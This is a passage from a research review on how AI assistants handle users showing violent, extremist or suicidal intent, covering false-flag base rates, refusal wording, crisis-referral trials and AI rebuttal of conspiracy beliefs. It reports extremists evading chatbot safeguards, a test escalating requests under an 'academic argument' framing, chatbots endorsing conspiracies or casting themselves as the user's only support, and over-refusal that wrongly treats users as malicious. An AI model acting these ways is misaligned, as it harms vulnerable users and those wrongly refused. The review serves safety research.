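The results also depend heavily on definitions. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), report that small differences in a category's definition can change the number of flagged conversations tenfold. The short definitions commonly used catch fiction with no real target and security questions that have legitimate uses. Berlin and Swanda wrote much longer definitions with explicit exceptions, but a small model still had difficulty applying them. In 93 per cent of its disagreements with a stronger model, the small model had flagged too much. It sometimes mistook a fictional character for a real target.

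*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labelled messages in which a user expressed an intent to physically harm someone else. The label excluded fiction, role-play, video games, metaphors and past intentions, but it included a parent's plan to spank a child, so counting the labelled messages would not show how many users were would-be attackers.

Yuan and colleagues also had difficulty judging intent in the safety-related ChatGPT prompts they used to test safe completions. They used software to sort the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the user's intent was unclear. The software was given only the prompt and tended to label some of the unclear ones malicious. Yuan and colleagues concede that intent can be subjective. For example, a request to exploit a flaw in a program could come from an attacker or from someone testing the program's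 security.

### How extremists use assistants

People planning attacks use chatbots. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) cites documented use in attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack. They allege the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

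There is also evidence of organised use. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Militants told researchers that the group used chatbots to make its explosives more powerful and improve its tactics, and ICCT reports that jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. They had little trouble getting around the safeguards.

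Some of what terrorist groups asked would not have looked dangerous. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. A stunt rider might ask the same question, and an assistant would have no obvious reason to refuse either.

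Much of the activity VOX-Pol describes involves pictures and videos rather than attack plans. It compared jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks devoted to violence for its own sake. Jihadist supporters mostly avoided gore and preferred symbols such as lions and horses. Some used interior-design tools to create pictures of luxurious rooms with propaganda showing on a television in the corner. Far-right users made comic images of terrorists, including one of the Christchurch killer on a child's pink bicycle.

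These examples show that being an extremist is different from asking for something dangerous. A person who makes propaganda images may be a committed supporter but not be planning an attack, and their request for a picture of a nice living room would not trigger any safeguards. In the second part of the series, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that current safeguards focus on obvious names, slogans and explicit harms, so they miss much of what extremists do with AI.

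The documented plots do not show what share of dangerous requests come from planners. Investigators look through a suspect's chats after an attack or an arrest, but they have no reason to look through those of the many people who asked similar questions and hurt nobody.

### Exploring an idea, seeking means, expressing distress

What a person wants matters more for redirection than which group they belong to, because a substitute can work only if it gives them enough of what they came for. A student and a person with a grievance may both be exploring an idea, while one person with a grievance may be looking for an argument and another for a weapon.

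Someone exploring an idea is the easiest to satisfy. If a young man asks an assistant whether immigrants are deliberately replacing the native population, an accurate answer addresses his question. The Redirect Method was based on the assumption that its audience wanted such answers. But some people who explore an idea want agreement more than information, like the girl who pictured an "Islamic Disney World" because she looked only at material she liked. An accurate answer does not give them the agreement they want.

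AI assistants sometimes agree with a user's extremist views. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots with prompts that expressed antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, and graded about 1,800 responses. Gab.ai's Arya, a fringe chatbot, did far worse than the rest, with 162 of its 180 responses graded high-risk. Among mainstream systems, about one response in 30 was high-risk. The higher-risk responses most often endorsed a conspiracy theory, and less often directly encouraged violence. Because the test used invented users, it can't show whether a real person would accept a correction, but it does show that someone corrected by one chatbot could get a more flattering answer from another.

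Privacy may make this worse. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation points out that conversations with AI have fewer checks and balances than social media, where other people may object to what someone writes.

A person seeking practical means to harm others wants something much more specific. Someone who intends to poison a colleague needs a poison that works, so an overview of toxicology or a list of safe cleaning products is no use to them. A refusal may hinder them. The safer alternative cannot satisfy their request, but it might address the reason behind it. A woman who asks for a way to disable a violent ex-partner may want to be safe, and help with locks, a court order and somewhere to stay could give her that.

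People expressing distress often ask for something that would not solve their problem. Someone who asks for a painless way to die may want their pain to stop, or want somebody to notice it. A good substitute could serve them better than what they asked for. The clinicians interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) would ask why someone is making such a request. They noted that language models are bad at this, and discussed a model that had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. The refusal was reasonable, but a clinician would also have wanted to know why the person was looking for it.

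### Is a determined planner the hardest to divert?

Redirection seems likely to work worst on someone determined to commit violence. The defector who spoke to Green thought that by the day he left to join IS, the truth about it would have come too late. Someone planning violence has often already put in time and effort, and a video or a helpline does nothing to help them carry out the plan. Boko Haram's members also had colleagues to teach them how to get what they wanted from a chatbot.

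However, the claim is partly true by definition. If "determined" just means that nothing will change the person's mind, redirection will fail. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure determination separately, for example by whether the person has chosen a target and a date, and then compare how people with and without such plans respond to redirection.

ICCT's count of known plots cannot show whether redirection stopped any planners, or how many, either. It includes only plots whose planners kept going long enough to be noticed, so it would miss anyone who asked about explosives, read a thoughtful reply and gave up.

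Risk also seems a poor guide to how hard people are to influence. Facebook's counter-speech worked only on higher-risk users, while the Nigerian video had a clear effect only on milder ones. Neither study concerned people planning attacks.

Someone who intends to attack their old workplace may expect to die there, and may be in despair as well as angry. If so, an offer of help could appeal to them, even though it wouldn't help them carry out the attack.

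The claim is therefore most convincing for organised groups and for people who have settled on a target and a method. It is much weaker for someone who asks about weapons while furious and has decided nothing. An assistant usually cannot tell these people apart, so it should offer help to anyone who asks about means rather than assume they are beyond reach. It should also withhold the dangerous information, because the offer of help cannot be relied on for protection.

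### What a keyword reveals and what a conversation reveals

Even a short search query sometimes makes the user's intent very clear. An American court sentenced Christopher Hasson to thirteen years in prison after investigators found that he was plotting domestic terrorism. He had searched Google for "how can white people rise against the jews". But Dylann Roof, who murdered worshippers at a church in Charleston in 2015, may have searched for "black on white crime", which a criminologist could easily have typed too.

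Greer and Ramalingam, who presented the 2019 campaign at the Washington Institute, preferred searches to social media posts because people post with an audience in mind. They argued that a search gives a better view of what someone really wants. This is partly because a search engine shows its results whatever the searcher's motives are, so searchers gain nothing by hiding them.

Conversations with an assistant are also private, and they contain far more information than a search query. The user may mention a name, a date, a job or a bad week. OpenAI points out that a worrying pattern may emerge across separate conversations.

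Unlike a search keyword, a message to an assistant can include the user's reason for asking, but that reason may be untrue. An assistant can also refuse, which gives the user a reason to present the request differently. Testers do this routinely. One set of test prompts reproduced in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) starts by asking the chatbot how to hurt oneself. A later prompt asks about self-harm "for the sake of an academic argument", and the prompts after that ask for more and more detail. Some real students do want an academic answer. If people with bad intentions learn to mention an essay as often as students do, mentioning one no longer helps an assistant tell them apart.

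More information helps only if the assistant uses it. In tests by Dukić and colleagues, the prompts moved from early curiosity through settled beliefs towards real-world action, which should have made an attentive listener more concerned. Yet the average risk of mainstream chatbots' responses rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as the conversations went on. The chatbots tended to keep the style of response they had started with. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation while recognising where it was heading.

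People find it hard to judge intent too. Berlin and Swanda had three people label a public set of harmful test requests using the same detailed definition of non-violent crime. They disagreed about whether there was criminal intent in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for three AI models. When the models disagreed about real conversations, the text often didn't contain the answer, and a human could break the tie only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of users in general.

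### Why most flags are wrong

Violence is rare, which poses a further problem for even a very good detector. Suppose that users intend violence in 100 of an assistant's 1,000,000 conversations, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but generous to the detector.

| | Intends violence | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
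| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged conversations in which the user really intends violence is:

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

That is about one in 112 flags. The detector wrongly flags only a small percentage of harmless conversations, but it checks almost a million of them. Catching more of the dangerous users barely helps, because even if the detector found all 100, the share of correct flags would still be just under 1 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

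*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that label people as at high risk of violence, including those that American courts use before trial. Studies of these tools rarely report how many of the people labelled high-risk go on to be violent. AI companies could publish the equivalent figure for their detectors, which would be more informative than an accuracy score.

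Longer definitions written by Berlin and Swanda cut how often two leading models disagreed about whether a user intended harassment, from 24 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000. That is a great improvement, but if the models disagreed about violent intent at the same rate, the disputed conversations would still outnumber those with real violent intent by ten to one.

A second, independent detector with the same accuracy would help. Of the 10,089 flagged conversations, it would keep 81 of the dangerous ones and about 100 of the others, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the detectors are unlikely to be independent, because both may well wrongly flag the same realistic murder scene. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts, on the grounds that automated systems may not fully capture intent. But an assistant has to reply within seconds, usually before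 a person could review the conversation.

A flag for suicide is more likely to be right than a flag for violence because suicide is a more common subject. If 1,500 of the million conversations showed suicidal intent, the same detector would catch 1,350 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 others, so about one flag in eight would be right. The 1,500 figure is based on OpenAI's rate for weekly users. The rate per conversation is probably lower, but suicide flags would still be right far more often than violence flags.

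The Redirect Method also had to deal with the rarity of violence, since most people who search for extremist material never hurt anyone. It could tolerate this because it was aimed at sympathy with extremism, which is far more common than violent intent, and because an unwanted advert does the searcher almost no harm.

### What this means for the wording

In the example, more than 99 of every 100 people redirected by a flag for violence have no violent intent, so the message should be written for them. A reply such as "I can't help you plan an attack, but here is a number for people who want to leave extremism" would be wrong about nearly everyone who received it. Regular users would also see such messages eventually. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, 100 harmless conversations will trigger one on average.

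A better reply discusses the information without commenting on the user's character. When asked the question about knives and stadiums, an assistant might decline to discuss ways of getting past security, then explain in general terms how venues search visitors. It could add that it can also help if the user is worried about what they or someone else might do. The security manager and the novelist can ignore this offer, and the angry fan can accept it without admitting to anything.

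The Redirect Method avoided lecturing people in order to get clicks. An assistant should avoid accusations mainly because they would usually be false.

Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* found refusals especially hurtful when the model had wrongly treated them as risky or malicious. One user had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model took it as a request for medical advice. Users wanted a chance to explain what they meant. It is sensible for an assistant to ask, and the answer can reasonably change the tone of its reply and the kind of help it offers. But the answer should not be enough to unlock instructions for causing serious harm, since a false explanation is easy to give.

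A vague, conditional offer would be wrong when the user has been explicit. If someone names the person they want to stab, the general rarity of violence is no longer much of a guide to their intentions, and the assistant can respond directly to what they wrote. Asking a user plainly whether they are thinking of killing themselves also makes sense, even at one in eight, because someone who isn't can say so and carry on. Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies offer de-escalation and referrals well before any sign of imminent harm, which is practical only if the wording suits people who turn out to need neither.

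## What do people do after an assistant declines and offers something else?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people accept what an AI assistant offers after it declines a request. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people rate different kinds of refusal, and from trials that test whether people in distress take up a referral to a crisis line. In the experiments, people prefer a partial answer to a bare refusal. The trials have produced conflicting results on whether addressing people's worries makes them more likely to use a helpline.

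### Adding an option or withholding one

The Redirect Method left the search results in place, so people had little reason to resent its adverts or look for a way around them. But an assistant usually withholds what the user asked for before offering something else. The user can then accept the offer, rephrase the request, leave, or look for the same thing elsewhere.

This also changes what counts as success. An advert could do nothing for people who ignored it, but an assistant's refusal may prevent harm even if nobody wants the alternative. The assistant may also fail to prevent harm when someone accepts the alternative but finds the dangerous information elsewhere.

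Suppose 100 people in distress ask an assistant how to make a poisonous gas, and it declines and gives each of them a crisis line number. Thirty find the instructions elsewhere, and ten, including five of those thirty, contact the crisis line. So 10 per cent follow the referral, and 70 per cent never get the instructions. Neither figure is the success rate, since some of the 70 might never have used the instructions anyway.

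### What chat logs and interviews show

Researchers have large collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, but no large study seems to have examined what users do after a refusal. Even in such a study, researchers could not tell from the logs whether a user who stopped typing had taken the advice, given up or opened another assistant.

*MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot project that collected users' notes on how their conversations had turned out, illustrates what logs miss. One participant sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation four out of five, so the transcript looked like a success. Only the participant's note showed that about a tenth of the material was inaccurate. The project examined poor answers rather than refusals, but its users similarly had to choose whether to give up, switch tools or keep trying.

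Some users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* came to accept a refusal later, while others abandoned the system. One person "opted for Gemini" after ChatGPT refused their request. Interviews like these show that each reaction occurs, but not how common it is.

The clinicians in the same study thought that assistants, unlike therapists, lacked a way to repair the relationship after a refusal. Participants suggested that the assistant could check in later and, if the user had not called anyone, encourage them to pause the chat and do so. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) warns that when an assistant repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and suggesting a next step.

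When a user asks again after a refusal, their motive is hard to judge, because an honest user may add the same explanation that a dishonest one invents. A second attempt can succeed, as it did for Tech Against Terrorism's testers, but users have less to gain from trying again if the assistant decides based on how dangerous its reply would be rather than on the reason they give.

### Which refusals do people mind least?

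For *Let Them Down Easy!*, researchers asked 480 Americans to rate eight replies each. Before each reply, participants read a question and were told to imagine having either a harmless or a malicious motive for asking it. They then used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how helpful and frustrating the reply was and whether they would use the system again.

| Reply | What it did |
|---|---|
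| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason |
| Redirection | Declined and suggested related, safer information |
| Partial answer | Gave general information without practical details |
| Full answer | Did everything the user asked |

Participants liked the full answer best and the direct refusal least. The partial answer lowered positive ratings less than half as much as the direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between, with explanations rated slightly higher, so offering an alternative did not by itself make a refusal more welcome than giving a reason did.

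The partial answers had the advantage of seeming to comply, because they were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing. An honest assistant might not want that advantage. A safe completion can give the same general information while being open about what it leaves out, but the experiment did not test whether people would like that as much.

The assigned motive made little difference overall. People preferred a full answer even when they were imagining a malicious purpose, so a company that trained its assistant only to satisfy users would teach it to help with harmful requests. However, the participants were role-playing and had nothing at stake. One question was a request for classic jokes, which the person with the malicious motive wanted to make offensive. Someone desperate for a weapon or a way to die may react differently.

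In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated refusals. They showed 599 people a series of 18 replies to general questions, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, the system never, occasionally or often refused, with or without an explanation.

Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. If that holds for safety refusals, a better explanation will do little to satisfy a crime novelist whose harmless questions keep being refused. However, the refusals in this experiment were due to missing or conflicting information, and a safety refusal may also imply that the user has bad intentions. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch in which users rated responses substantially lower when they refused on ethical grounds.

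They also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. A less careful chatbot may therefore attract people who have been refused by another assistant, even if they don't particularly trust it.

### Do people follow a referral to a crisis line?

Ratings do not measure whether people call the hotlines they are offered. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them. Two randomised trials have tested ways of encouraging people to use such services.

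The first was on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see things differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, followed people who joined in August and September 2017. Morris co-founded Koko. The app randomly assigned each new user to one of two groups, and its classifiers and moderators then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis.

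Every user in crisis saw a list of suitable services. The control group then went back to the app. Koko asked the other group how likely they were to use the services, and only about a fifth said "very likely". The rest could pick from a menu of common worries and read a short response to each. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

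The second trial, which copied this idea, ran on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts but did not expect to contact the helpline. Each chose a reason for their reluctance from a list. Half then received a message responding to that reason, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from counsellors. The others received the website's usual general advice. At the end, everyone could click a button marked "exit" or one marked "helpline".

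| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,580 in crisis | 1,222 |
| People who completed it | 652 | 772 |
| Outcome | said they had tried a crisis service | clicked on the helpline button |
| Result with responses to worries | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Result without them | 39.8% | 35.7% |

Koko's intervention appeared to work, but the Dutch one made no significant difference to clicks.

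#### Why the two results may differ

Koko relied on what people said they had done. It sent the follow-up question five hours later, and only 41 per cent replied. If everyone who did not reply had used no service, the rates would be 20.5 per cent with the intervention and 16.1 per cent without it. The gap would then be about four percentage points instead of nine.

People may also have understood the question loosely. Among those who told Koko that it had flagged them by mistake, 41 per cent of those who answered the follow-up said they had tried a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had in fact been in crisis. Others may have counted opening a link as trying a service, which would make the rates for both groups too high. The people who had just read reasons to use a helpline may also have felt more pressure to say they had used one.

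The Dutch results are a reason to take this concern seriously. People who received the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, but they were no more likely to click the button they were shown. People's stated willingness to seek help can therefore rise without any visible change in their behavior. Clicks are also an imperfect measure, since someone might click but not make contact, or leave without clicking and call the next day.

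Another possible explanation is that the questions mattered more than the responses. On Koko, only the intervention group had to consider whether they would use a service and what might stop them. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to name a reason for their reluctance, so the trial tested only the tailored message. If naming a worry helps people reconsider it, we would expect an effect on Koko but not in the Dutch trial. Koko users who explored more worries were no more likely to use a service, which also casts doubt on the value of the responses, though the Koko trial was too small to be conclusive.

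About a third of the Dutch participants clicked through to the helpline, whether or not they saw the tailored message, whereas fewer than 10 per cent of people who take the website's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. The simple choice between two buttons may have raised the rate, but these participants were also volunteers who had stayed to the end of a study. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking, the rates fall to 20 per cent with the tailored message and 24 per cent without it.

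#### How much uptake is realistic?

Many people do not follow referrals even from trained counsellors. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, includes a study of 376 callers to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. In that study, 44 per cent of the suicidal or crisis callers whom the Lifeline had referred to mental health care went on to use it. A one-line referral from an assistant should not be expected to do much better.

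In a study of ResourceBot, a tool that encourages people with suicidal thoughts to use crisis services, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) asked participants why they had not used those services. The most common reasons were that they thought the services would not help, wanted to cope alone, or found that getting help took too much time or effort. Correcting a misunderstanding about the police would not address any of these reasons.

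People may also get help that a count of helpline contacts would miss. De Beaumont's *How do Americans seek help in mental health crises* describes a study in which most adults who had a crisis in the past year sought help, but few used formal crisis services such as the 988 line. They more often turned to doctors and therapists they already knew, or to informal support. If someone closes a chat and phones their sister, the assistant's referral may have worked even though no crisis service recorded it.

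There is no comparable published figure for general-purpose assistants. Press Gazette reports that 26 per cent of ChatGPT users say they would click on at least one media link in a reply, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI summary. This suggests people often stop once they have a chatbot's answer, but wanting to read a news article is very different from needing a crisis line.

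The missing figure matters because so many people see these referrals. Bentley et al. (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. If a better referral raised the share who contacted a service by four percentage points, as in the cautious reading of the Koko trial, about 50,000 more people would contact one each week. If the Dutch result is the better guide, improving the referral might have no effect.

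### When the user turns down the referral

Among Koko users who were reluctant to use a crisis service, the most common reason was "I just want to chat", which 53 per cent chose. An assistant can chat with them, whereas a search advert could not. Many people may therefore turn down the referral and keep talking.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how 17 chatbots respond when a user turns down referrals to outside help. In 2,550 conversations run in September 2026, a scripted user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then declined each referral with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Each conversation continued until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help or the user had declined ten times.

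Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after the user first said no, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In each of the five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make a person less inclined to look for anyone else.

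Only 2 per cent of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues recommend borrowing this question from suicide prevention training. The question is sensible and has some support from the Koko trial, but the Dutch trial gives no reason to expect a tailored response to lead to many more calls.

The simulated user would have kept saying no whatever the chatbot did, so the test cannot show which approach works best. A real person might call after the third suggestion, or leave because the chatbot kept repeating it. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

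### Looking for the same thing elsewhere

Some assistants are much more permissive than others. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of 166 prompts from categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score mostly means that a model answered more of the prompts. Hermes 4, whose weights anyone can download, scored 57 in its reasoning mode, and GPT-5 scored 11.

Hermes 4 is not typical of all open-weight models. OpenAI's own open models scored about 5, lower than GPT-5, while Grok 4, a commercial model that users cannot download, scored 51. These models date from August 2025, but the gap shows that refusals depended heavily on the developer. Even the makers of Hermes 4 counted refusals as correct in three categories, including suicide and self-harm.

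Users can also turn to a search engine, which is often the easiest option. If the first page of results answers the question, the refusal delays them by about a minute. The delay is longer if the information is scattered, technical or hard to check. Some people will give up or calm down during that time, but nobody seems to have measured how many, so we can't infer how many people use search from the fact that it is available.

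When people find refused information elsewhere, the case for withholding it weakens much more than the case for offering help. In the poisonous gas example, 30 people found the instructions despite the refusal, but five of them still contacted the crisis line. A refusal alone would have given those five no help. The possibility that someone will find the information anyway is a reason to offer help before they leave.

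But the refusal may also drive users away. If a man in despair switches to a chatbot that gives him the instructions he asked for and offers no help, he may be worse off than if he had stayed with an assistant that withheld them and kept talking to him. How the first assistant declines could affect whether he stays. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that partial answers reduced people's willingness to use the system again less than direct refusals did, but it measured only what people said they would do, not whether they returned.

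Displacement also makes a company's own records misleading, as with the reThink sessions that had only one warning. Someone who stopped asking may have given up, got help or gone to another chatbot. To find out which, researchers would have to ask them or, with their permission, follow what they did across several services.

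## What should the safer resource be?

The Redirect Method began by sending people to videos, and some later versions sent them to counsellors. An AI assistant's main options after declining a request are to argue against a belief, refer the user to a human service, do a harmless version of the task, or carry on the conversation. The best choice depends on what the user wants, and for some users none of these is a good substitute.

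The strongest evidence is for counter-arguments. In randomised experiments, a short factual exchange with an AI model lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by up to a fifth, although the participants were survey volunteers, not people looking for extremist material. In other tests, some chatbots encouraged users' grievances instead of questioning them.

### Four places to send someone

Suppose a 17-year-old has read that migrants are deliberately replacing the native population, and asks an assistant to write a manifesto calling for attacks on migrants. After declining, the assistant could explain the population figures, or give him the phone number of an organisation that helps people leave extremist groups. It could offer to help with a harmless version of the task, an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules. Or it could ask why he is so angry and keep talking with him.

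| Destination | Exploring an idea | Seeking means to harm | Expressing distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Good fit if the question is about facts | Little use, unless the plan rests on a false belief | Poor fit, and may feel like a telling-off |
| Human service | More than most users need | May help with the reason behind the request | Best fit, if the user is willing and the service is open |
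| Harmless version of the task | Useful to students and writers | No use to someone set on the harm | Rarely relevant |
| Continued conversation | Good fit if the assistant will disagree | May bring out the reason, but gives the user more chances to extract information | Useful until a person can take over |

A counter-argument can occasionally dissuade even someone planning violence. A man who wants to attack a clinic because he thinks its staff are secretly sterilising patients might drop the plan if he stopped believing that. The same counter-argument wouldn't dissuade a man who wants to attack the clinic because his ex-wife works there.

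The harmless version of the task is the only one of the four options that gives ordinary users most of what they wanted, so it makes sense as the default when nothing else in the conversation is worrying. Its effect on other users is unknown. Writing a lawful essay might give the 17-year-old a better outlet for his anger, or it might help him refine his grievance.

None of the four suits someone who has chosen a target and only needs a working method, or someone who mainly wants agreement. They also have little to offer the people in the Redirect Method's audience who hoped to find a cause or a community. A good youth worker might help them find one, but a video or a chatbot can't provide it. For all these users, an assistant can prevent harm only by withholding what is dangerous.

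### From videos to counselling

The people running redirection programmes gradually came to doubt that videos alone were enough. VOX-Pol describes later programmes that connect people with organisations offering counselling, help finding work, and mental health support. Someone who clicked could then get months of individual help with whatever had led them to look for extremist material.

The old and new approaches overlapped. Moonshot tested adverts for mental health services in 2017, but the later American campaign described by the Washington Institute still sent people to videos. Moonshot had advertised psychosocial support, which covers people's circumstances as well as their state of mind, before its programme in Ontario and Quebec. Its account of that programme cites a warning from the Canadian Mental Health Association that the general public's mental health had deteriorated.

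During Moonshot's Canada-wide campaign, people made more than 25,000 searches about white supremacist conspiracy theories such as the "Great Replacement", which the 17-year-old had read about. Moonshot also tried to make its videos more relevant by offering playlists about the specific theories, but these did not significantly increase viewing time. A playlist can't respond to someone's particular reasons for believing a theory, which may be why the tailoring made so little difference.

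### What the mental health adverts showed

In the 2017 test, Moonshot and the Gen Next Foundation compared how often different groups clicked on mental health adverts. The National reported that people searching for far-right material were 48 per cent more likely to click than a comparison group, and those searching for Islamist extremist material were 47 per cent more likely. Axios reported that people searching for the most violent content clicked 115 per cent more often.

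These percentages compare one click-through rate with another, so they can make a small difference look large. If 2 per cent of the comparison group clicked, a rate 48 per cent higher would be about 3 per cent, and a rate 115 per cent higher would be 4.3 per cent. At those rates, more than 95 in every 100 people searching for the most violent material would not have clicked the advert.

The result does not show that extremist searchers had a greater need for mental health care. Some may have been in distress, but they may also have been more likely to click on any advert. The adverts may have had fewer competitors too, since most companies don't want to appear beside a search for torture videos. Someone who had just watched such a video might also have clicked because the video upset them. A useful check would be to show both groups an unrelated advert, such as one for car insurance. If the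 extremist searchers clicked on that 48 per cent more often as well, the original finding would be very weak evidence of a greater need for mental health care.

A click doesn't show that the resource helped, either. The person may have closed the page, found a waiting list, or seen a counsellor who didn't know how to talk about extremism. Axios noted that many former extremists consider mental health care and social work critical to leaving violent movements. Their experience is a good reason to offer such help, but it leaves out people who received the same help and stayed.

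Moonshot's test does support the more modest conclusion that people looking for extremist material do not automatically reject an offer of mental health support, which was worth knowing before paying for counsellors.

### Can an assistant talk someone out of a belief?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,190 participants each described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model summarized each answer in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each participant's own reasons over several rounds, except in a randomly chosen control group, which discussed an unrelated topic. Afterwards, all participants rated their statement again.

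Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and colleagues report in the public record of their data that participants also became less convinced of conspiracy theories they had not discussed. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false. Earlier corrections of conspiracy theories mostly had modest effects, which often disappeared among committed believers.

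#### Which part of the conversation works?

The 2024 experiment did not show whether people had responded to the evidence, the friendly tone or the apparent neutrality of a machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments with 2,193 American adults, which changed one feature at a time. The first used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| Version | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
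|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| A single message written for that person | 11.8 |
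| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Taking away the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model still disagreed with participants but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In nine out of ten of those conversations, it asked participants in its first message to think of the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. In the other versions, a friendlier tone was not associated with a larger change in belief.

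The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half the standard effect or more, so tone or length may still have smaller benefits. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including sources and precise details. But the overall pattern is hard to explain unless the evidence caused most of the effect.

The Redirect Method's adverts did not openly try to change people's minds, but in the AI experiment, belief fell almost as much when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change theirs. An assistant therefore probably doesn't need to disguise its purpose once the conversation has started. However, the participants had already agreed to take part, while a searcher still had to decide whether to click on an advert.

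The method also relied on personal stories from defectors and residents. The weak result for storytelling suggests that a chatbot should concentrate on checkable facts. It doesn't show that those videos were a mistake, because a chatbot's analogy differs from the testimony of someone who lived under IS.

The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the standard conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 per cent. An assistant could therefore put a useful counter-argument in the same reply as its refusal, without a long discussion first.

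The effects were partial, however. In the second experiment's standard conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23 per cent ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5 per cent after the unrelated conversation.

#### Trust in the machine

People do not seem to change their minds simply because a machine tells them to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbot had a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI. This second result is especially useful because it comes from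 a separate group of researchers, while most of the other studies share authors.

Trust in AI still makes some difference to how well an assistant can persuade people. Combining three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people with relatively low trust in AI lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group, and that the effect grew with trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as biased. Someone who believes that technology companies are part of the conspiracy may dismiss an assistant's evidence before reading it.

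#### Prejudice and hostility

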